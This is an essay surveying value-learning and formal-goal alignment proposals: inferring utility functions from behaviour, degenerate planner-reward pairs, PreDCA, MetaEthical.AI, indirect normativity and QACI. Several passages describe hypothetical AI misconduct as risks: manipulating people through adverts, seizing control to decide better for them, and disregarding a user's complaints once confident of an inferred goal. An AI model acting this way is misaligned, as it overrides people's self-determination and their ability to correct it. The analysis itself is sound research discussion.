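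Some assumptions of this kind are uncontroversial, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This assumption excludes the mirror images but not $(p_g, R_\pi)$, according to which people always get what they want. The designer therefore also has to assume that people make mistakes and say something about which ones. The bounded-reasoner model does this for errors that come from too little thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann also point to an attempt to start with a planner that makes only random errors and let it adapt to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. They call this promising and hope that, with a few minimal assumptions, the rest can be learned from data.

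Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one of their examples, Alice has a full house at poker and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, as if he has them, but Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Both explanations make her rational, but their reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. An observer who could read her algorithm could tell which explanation was right, because the first involves calculating the odds from the cards and the second involves estimating them from Bob's behaviour.

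This only works if the observer knows what each part of the algorithm stands for. A programmer might have named a variable "chance of winning", but neurons have no such labels. In practice, people would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this ordinary method already relies on many normative assumptions.

### Ambiguity with a known planner

Even if the designer knew the correct planner, behaviour would not fully determine the utility function. Ng and Russell discussed this ambiguity in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning. Some of it is harmless, such as whether every utility is multiplied by 100. Some arises because the record covers too few situations. If someone takes the bus to work in a town without trains, we can't tell from their commute how they feel about trains. Armstrong and Mindermann report that watching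 a person act optimally in every possible environment would resolve this second kind of ambiguity.

When rewards can depend on the move from one state to the next, however, one kind of ambiguity remains in every environment. Suppose a person counts anything that comes a day later at half its value. They can eat a plain cake today, which is worth 3, or order a better one for tomorrow. One candidate assigns 0 to ordering and 4 to eating the better cake. Another assigns 2 to ordering and 0 to eating it, so all the pleasure is in looking forward to it. The better cake is worth 2 today under both candidates, so both predict that the person will take the plain one.

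This is an instance of potential shaping. Choose any bounded function Φ on states, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is the person's discount factor. Over a whole plan, the additions cancel except at the start:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The value of every plan from the same starting state $s_0$ changes by the same amount, so the choices stay the same. In the cake example, γ is 0.5, and Φ is 4 once the person has ordered and 0 otherwise.

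The ambiguity matters if the machine is more patient than the person. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordering the better cake is worth 3.6 under the first candidate and still 2 under the second. The machine would order it under the first candidate and buy the plain cake under the second. Observing the same person with a different discount factor could distinguish the candidates, but people can't change how impatient they are on request.

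### Errors from a wrong planner

A mistake about the planner can be harmless. Suppose a person picks each option a with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u(a)}$, and the designer's β is twice the true one. If the designer infers the utilities from the choice frequencies, the differences between them will be half their true size. This changes neither the order of the options nor the choices between gambles.

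A mistake about the discount factor does more damage. Suppose someone chooses A today, worth 3, over B in three days, worth 10. Their daily discount factor is 0.5, so B is worth only 1.25 to them today. If the designer assumes a factor of 0.9, the choice implies that B is worth less than 3/0.729, or about 4.1. Suppose a machine using this estimate then has to choose for the person between A and a coin flip for B or nothing, both available immediately. The flip is worth 5 to the person, but the machine values it at no more than 2.1 and takes A. Seeing the person repeat the original choice a thousand times would only make the machine more confident in its wrong estimate.

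The designer could detect this error if the record also contained choices between A and B without a delay. The person would take B even at poor odds, the candidate would mispredict those choices, and the designer could suspect the planner. If the record contains only one kind of choice, the designer will not see these mispredictions. The likelihood can even be very high, because a wrong planner with a suitably wrong utility function may predict every recorded choice.

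Armstrong and Mindermann cite work showing that a machine with a misspecified model of someone's reward function can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. They take this as a reason to stay nearly agnostic in some settings, which conflicts with their own need for added assumptions. An assumption strong enough to exclude the degenerate planner-reward pairs may also exclude the true one. A designer could keep several planners in the search and have the machine ask before acting when they disagree, as the sandwich drone does, but this helps only if at least one planner is roughly right.

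### The choice of programming language

Program length depends on the language, and in a search for values, more data may never remove the effect of that choice. The length of the shortest program differs between any two universal languages by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. When programs make different predictions, enough data outweighs this constant. But a right pair and its degenerate counterparts predict the same choices, so no amount of data about choices can offset a 100-bit difference in their lengths.

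This gives the language more influence than it has over AIXI's predictions, though Leike and Hutter showed that a bad language can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a language in which the string 0 stands for the right planner and reward function, and every other pair takes an extremely long program. A search in that language finds the right pair immediately, but nobody could construct the language without already knowing the pair. An equally valid language assigns 0 to the mirror-image pair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider what makes a language reasonable to be a long-standing open problem.

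Between these extremes, a designer could choose a programming language with short names for things like temptation, forgetting and wishful thinking. Planners that resemble people would then be short, and planners that always pick the worst option could be long. A language model's prior over programs probably already favors human-like planners to some degree, because its training text is full of explanations of why people do things. Choosing such a language is another way of adding normative assumptions, but they are harder to inspect when they are spread across a vocabulary.

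### Checking the answer

The designer has to decide whether to trust the search's result. In a forum discussion about extracting an agent's values from its behaviour, one participant argued that there is no feedback to guide this decision. Moderate errors are tolerable in a model that predicts what someone will do in the next hour, because its predictions can soon be checked, but a claim about what the person really wants cannot be checked this way. The designer would therefore have to get the cognitive science, the decision theory and the prior right on the first attempt.

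A second participant replied with a thought experiment about an alien species, the Zerg, whose values and biases differ from ours. If the Zerg cooperated, thousands of brilliant people studying them for generations would probably come to understand what they want. The participant compared this to discovering physical laws, which Solomonoff's induction describes mathematically, and expected that someone could specify the discovery of values too.

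The same participant also defended the assumption that people have values to find. If people had no real values to pursue imperfectly, it would be unclear what made a biased choice wrong. Someone who notices a bias in their own behaviour usually thinks "that was stupid, I should have done the other thing" rather than "I don't know what I want".

Another participant answered that people might not maximise fixed preferences, for several ordinary reasons. Their preferences may change over time or depend on which options are available. They may consist of several processes with different goals, or revise their preferences on reflection in ways that depend on what they happen to think about first. The participant asked what the search would return for a committee, where the right answer is presumably some kind of bargain. The defender offered a partial solution for committees that decide efficiently,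 meaning that no member could do better without another doing worse. Under suitable conditions, such a committee's decisions maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities, which the search could find. But few real committees decide efficiently, so this doesn't solve the problem for most of them.

The argument about bias shows that we talk as if people's values were distinct from their behaviour, but not that those values form a single utility function or that a record of behaviour determines them. The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks, because physicists can reject a theory that makes false predictions, while a degenerate pair makes no false predictions. The people studying the Zerg might well succeed, but they would rely on their own ideas about what counts as a mistake.

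The simplest check still available is to see whether a candidate correctly ranks scenarios whose order is obvious. A parent's utility function should rank a future in which their child recovers from an illness above one in which the child dies. The constant function ranks the two equally. So does $R_\pi$, because it depends only on whether the parent acts as they normally would in each situation. The mirror image of a sensible function ranks them the wrong way round. A handful of such comparisons would expose all the degenerate pairs in the smoker example.

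Passing these tests would not establish that a candidate is right. Fifty two-way comparisons eliminate all but about one in $10^{15}$ of the candidates that answer at random, but a list of every string up to 100 bits has about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ entries, so a great many could pass by luck. The defender in the forum discussion conceded that the scenarios have to be simple and that a function could pass them all and still recommend something terrible elsewhere, but argued that passing counts for more when there are independent, principled reasons to believe the function is correct. The expected answers also come from the designer, so these tests are also normative assumptions, though unusually safe ones.

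Held-out choices are a weaker check here than in ordinary machine learning. Suppose the designer runs the search on 800 of 1,000 two-way choices and tests the result on the other 200. A program that stores the first 800 choices in a table and guesses on new ones will get about 100 of the 200 right, so the test rules it out. A program that has captured the person's habits may get 190 right. A degenerate pair built from that program gets the same score, as does any other pair that makes the same predictions. As Christiano observes on Arbital, the rule that more accurate models are better does not help separate the good part of human decisions from the bad.

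The designer can make the test more informative by choosing new situations in which the leading candidates disagree. De Font-Reaulx's idea that people derive many of their values from their other values suggests one such situation. The shopper who buys whatever comes in green packaging may care about the packaging or about harm to the environment. Someone could tell her that green packaging has nothing to do with environmental harm and watch what she buys next. If she cares about harm and believes this, she has no reason to keep choosing green, whereas the news makes no difference if she cares about the packaging. This tests how the candidate connects one value to another, which a record of routine purchases can't do. But a program that reproduces her complete policy also predicts how she reacts to the news, so the test distinguishes goals only if we assume an ordinary planner.

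Testing a candidate on later behaviour has a further problem if the machine can influence that behaviour. A system that shows someone a manipulative advert and sees them buy the product may conclude that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the purchase fits two explanations. The person may be rationally pursuing a utility function that includes the product, or the advert may have overridden their planner. They define overriding as putting someone in a situation where their behaviour serves their utility function badly, so identifying it requires knowing the utility function that the search is trying to find.

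A machine that maximises the right utility function could still be dangerous. In the formal model, if a person pursues their goals imperfectly, the machine achieves more utility by taking control and making better decisions for them than by leaving them alone. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the model does not yet represent self-determination, so if a person values making their own choices, the candidate utility function would need to include that value explicitly.

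## Using the search as a definition without running it

Someone can bet sensibly on a digit of π that nobody has computed. A one-dollar ticket that pays three dollars if the $10^{100}$th digit is even is worth about $1.50, since about half of the known digits are even. The digit is already fixed, so the bettor is uncertain only about the result of a calculation. A machine could reason the same way about a program search that would take too much computation to run. The designer defines its goal as "maximise the utility function that the search would return", and the machine acts on its best guess about that function.

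*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares a goal defined this way to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define even though counting them is infeasible. Number theory still gives a very accurate estimate: about one in $8.8 \times 10^{29}$ of the numbers in that range is prime. Nobody has a comparable theorem about what a person values, so the machine would have to rely on weaker evidence. People may have a similar problem with their own values. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* describes a person's morality as a compact specification rather than a list of verdicts, so the person can be wrong about what it implies.

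### Choosing an action under uncertainty

If the machine thinks that the search might return any of the functions $u_1, \ldots, u_n$, it picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i} P(\text{the search returns } u_i)\; u_i(a).$$

Suppose a machine is buying washing powder for the shopper who always buys whatever comes in green packaging. It assigns a probability of 0.7 that the search would return a function that values low environmental harm, and 0.3 that it would return one that values green packaging. Both functions range from 0 to 1.

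| Washing powder | Utility if she values low harm | Utility if she values green packaging | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box, harmful | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Plain refill, harmless | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Pale green carton, fairly harmless | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.73 |

The machine buys the carton, though it is not the best choice under either function. If further thought raises the first probability to 0.9, the refill is worth 0.9 and the carton 0.71, so the machine buys the refill.

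Knowing the result for certain would raise the expected utility from 0.73 to 1, so the machine should find out if doing so would lower utility by less than 0.27. It could run a smaller search, or ask the shopper, whose answer is evidence about choices in her record that the machine hasn't seen. One participant in a forum discussion worried that when the stakes are higher, a machine might use up an enormous share of the world's resources on the calculation.

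This approach removes the need to run the search, but it doesn't change what the search would return. If the result would be a degenerate pair, a machine that reasons well will work this out and maximise the wrong function. The main proposals of this kind therefore also change the definition.

### Kosoy's measure of intelligence and PreDCA

Vanessa Kosoy, the alignment researcher who came up with the Zerg thought experiment, starts from a measure of intelligence. To find out what an agent wants, she asks for which utility function it would count as highly intelligent. *PreDCA*, a summary of the protocol she later built on this idea, gives the measure as

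$$g(G \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \in \xi}\big[\,U(\lceil G\rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G\rceil, G^*)\,\big].$$

Here $G^*$ is the policy that the agent G actually follows, and π is a random policy from ξ, the policies it could have followed. $\lceil G\rceil$ is the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, so $U(\lceil G\rceil, \pi)$ is the utility that would result if π took the agent's place. The probability that the agent has the utility function U is proportional to $2^{g - K(U)}$, where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. For example, if one random policy in a million does at least as well as the agent by U, g is about 20, and if K(U) is 12 bits, U's score, g − K(U), is about 8.

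This formula avoids several degenerate results. Under the constant function all policies do equally well, so g is 0 and the score is negative. If a person does much better than chance by U, almost every random policy does at least as well as the person by −U, so −U also gets a g close to 0. The function that rewards exactly what the person did has a high g, but its program has to contain the person's whole policy. If the random policies follow the universal prior, the high g and the program's length roughly cancel out.

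The formula needs no separate planner because it assumes that people get what they want more often than a random policy would. That assumption is safe, but it doesn't distinguish a systematic error from a want. Suppose the wish to quit smoking takes 20 bits to specify, and one random policy in $2^{30}$ satisfies it at least as well as a smoker who gives in every Friday. The score is $30 - 20 = 10$. Adding a wish for cigarettes on Fridays takes eight more bits. If only one random policy in $2^{40}$ does as well as the smoker on this new function, the score rises to $40 - 28 = 12$. Under the formula, the smoker is then four times as likely to want his Friday cigarettes as to be failing to resist them.

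PreDCA stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, and it adds a way for the machine to find the person it should serve:

1. The machine works out which programs the physical world is running. If a calculator's program for 7 × 8 gave 54 instead of 56, the display would look different, so the calculator is running that program.
2. Among these programs it looks for precursors, agents that could have prevented the machine from existing by acting differently.
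3. Many programs could produce a precursor's behaviour, so it picks the one with the highest g − K(U).
4. It keeps the precursors that were causally close to it when it started, such as someone at the keyboard, and whose g is in the human range.
5. It combines their utility functions and maximises the result.

The first step requires hypotheses about both physics and what programs output. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* provides a theory of such hypotheses, which can be false, such as the hypothesis that 2 + 2 gives 5. K(U) is uncomputable, so nobody could run PreDCA exactly. Its formulas are meant for the machine to reason about and don't dictate the machine's algorithms.

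The protocol identifies the user as they were just before the machine started, so the machine can't gain anything by changing what the user wants. This avoids the problem of the manipulative advert, but it also ties the machine to the values the user held at that moment.

PreDCA is part of Kosoy's wider learning-theoretic agenda, and she has continued to recruit for it. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to a February 2025 post gauging interest in a mentorship programme for the agenda and to a January 2026 call for applicants.

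### Reading values from a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI uses a model of the person's brain as well as their behaviour. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The machine first looks for the decision algorithm that best compresses the person's behaviour and whose structure matches the causal processes in their brain. It then works out what the symbols in that algorithm refer to. This could reveal Alice's motive for her poker call, which can't be determined from her behaviour alone.

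Ku defines the brain's "rational utility function" as the one this algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions about what to value, without unrelated distortions. This can differ from the values the algorithm currently contains. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describes combining several people's functions by expressing each in terms of events in the world, then choosing something like a centre of gravity between them.

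A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* thought Ku's assumptions about ethics were too strong. In the commenter's view, people's fundamental norms leave their moral views very open, and the status games around them determine much of what they end up believing. If so, "better decisions about what to value" may have no single outcome.

### Defining values by deliberation

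Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a process that finds the right values instead of specifying the values. Christiano (2012) gave a precise version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. To his knowledge, it was the first exact goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. The designer makes a mathematical model of one person's brain, then describes an environment in which that person could reflect for centuries with powerful resources. The utility is whatever the person would finally output.

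The first step can itself be a search for the simplest program that reproduces the person's responses. But these programs are devices in the sense of Orseau and colleagues, with no utility function to identify, so degenerate pairs are not a problem. Every explanation of the smoker predicts the same answer from him after a year of thinking about cigarettes. If he would say that he wants to quit, the designer can use that answer without deciding which explanation is right. The designer must still assume that what the smoker says after long reflection counts for more than what he buys on Fridays.

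Preferring short programs causes a different problem here. Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may be mostly that description. Such a program contains no separate model of the person, so the designer can't easily move them into a quiet room for centuries. A time bound would help, since simulating the universe takes far too many steps.

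Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* extends the idea from worlds to actions. Christiano defines U(w) as how good he would judge a world w to be after idealised reflection, and U′(a) as the same judgement of an action a. The machine takes the action with the highest expected U′. If it used U instead, the designer would have to specify how it should calculate an action's consequences. U′ lets the designer leave that to the person reflecting as well, but that person has to become at least as good as the machine at foreseeing consequences.

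Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, uses a real episode instead of an imagined one. Leake proposed it because it was hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would pick out the right part of the user's mind. Suppose someone saves a question in a file on a computer and, a week later, saves an answer in another file. The machine has to estimate what the answer file would have contained if the question had been, for example, "What should the machine's goal be?" An answer could include a question for another week, and about 5,200 such weeks would add up to a century of thought.

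To do this, the machine has to replace the question in its model of the world with another. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* defines a "carver" function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, then locates the corresponding piece in other worlds. The function would return garbage in the vast majority of those worlds, and the hope is that the correct results outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson write out the full mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

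| Proposal | What the machine has to infer | Where the utility function comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded program search | A utility function that fits the recorded choices | Behaviour and a planner |
| PreDCA | The user's program and its most probable utility function | Behaviour and a better-than-chance assumption |
| MetaEthical.AI | The brain's decision algorithm | The algorithm's values after better decisions |
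| Indirect normativity | How a person would respond | The outcome of long deliberation |
| QACI | What a person would have answered | The answer to a different question |

### Inference or deliberation

One participant in the discussion of modelling people as AIXItl called the prior the open problem. They were pessimistic about solving it and preferred to let the modelled person's policy guide a process of deliberation. Deliberation only requires predictions of what people would say and do, while the prior has to describe how they fall short of their goals.

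Christiano makes a similar argument about committees that have not yet reached an efficient compromise. A search for that compromise would have to infer how the members would go on negotiating, so the designer might as well use the outcome of that negotiation directly.

Kosoy replies that a good inference method would recover the results of deliberation on its own. In her example, a patient who believes in homeopathy takes a homeopathic pill when there is no time to think, but takes a conventional one when given time to work out what a controlled trial implies. A wish to get well explains both choices if beliefs in the model can change with thought, so the conventional pill ranks higher under the inferred utility function. Kosoy admits that searching for mistaken beliefs and a utility function together might overfit.

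*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano's definition leaves all the work to simulated people. It proposes instead inferring the human decision procedure, improving it by its own standards, and using the resulting utility function. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the designer's modelling choices are implicitly ethical choices. For example, hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry may be part of why people care about others.

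Anyone can test predictions of what a person will say tomorrow, so deliberation does seem to avoid the harder problem. But predictions about centuries of thought are much less secure. If a model has a 99.9 per cent chance of predicting each day correctly, it has a 69 per cent chance of predicting a whole year correctly. Some of the errors won't matter, but nobody could tell which ones.

### Guesses that nobody can check

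Ordinary probability theory isn't enough for betting on the result of a calculation, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, as if the reasoner had already worked out all the proofs. A machine with an uncomputed goal needs sound probabilities for claims it can neither prove nor refute. Kosoy doubts that people's mathematical intuition is a good precedent, because it comes from statements with short proofs or refutations and may be useless for other statements. Christiano is less pessimistic. He thinks a person could serve the outcome of a very long deliberation to the best of their ability, and that a machine doing the same would be good enough if it handled short-term matters well, such as gathering resources.

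The machine also gets no feedback. Someone betting on distant digits of π can practise on the digits that people have computed. A designer could similarly run searches of up to 40 bits and check the machine's guesses against the results, but good guesses at 40 bits don't guarantee good ones at 240.

Kosoy suggests training the machine on artificial agents first. The designer generates agents with known utility functions, has the machine guess those functions from the agents' behaviour, and corrects its guesses. The machine then applies what it has learned to people. Christiano objects that this works only if the machine can't tell the artificial agents from people. It can detect that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it can't imitate how they do it, because checking a solution is easier than finding one. Agents that passed for people would therefore need most human abilities, and he expected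 powerful AI to arrive before anyone could build them. Language models that imitate human writing have since weakened this objection, but their imitations don't come with a known utility function to check the guesses against.

### Training, and mistakes in the definition

Developers train current AI systems to produce outputs that a person or program scores highly. A goal that nobody can evaluate provides no such scores, and Christiano concedes that a symbolic specification of preferences is unsuitable for training. Orthogonal, the organisation where Leake and Persson worked on QACI, divides its plan into a formal goal and an AI that takes such a goal as input and pursues it. The goal is of little use without that AI, and Kosoy strongly suspects that no one can train a system to pursue arbitrary symbolic goals.

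Christiano later changed his own definition, partly because it was unclear whether an AI able to acquire power could reason about centuries of hypothetical thought. The newer version relies on questions about people much like those who will actually live in the world the AI protects, which should be easier for such an AI to answer.

A formal goal also preserves any mistake its designer makes. Suppose the definition includes a planner with the wrong discount factor, so the search would undervalue everything the shopper has to wait for. When she complains, the machine treats her complaint only as evidence about what the search would return, and once it is sure of the result, it has no reason to act on what she says. Kosoy counts this among the weaknesses of PreDCA, in which a machine that is confident it has identified its users defers to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires.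 Small errors may matter too, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* cites Goodhart's law to argue that maximising a close approximation of the right function can lead to very different outcomes from maximising the function itself.

Deliberation offers some protection, because the person reflecting can notice and correct a mistake before answering. But they can't correct a mistake in the definition of the deliberation itself, such as a brain model that becomes a little more dogmatic with every simulated year.
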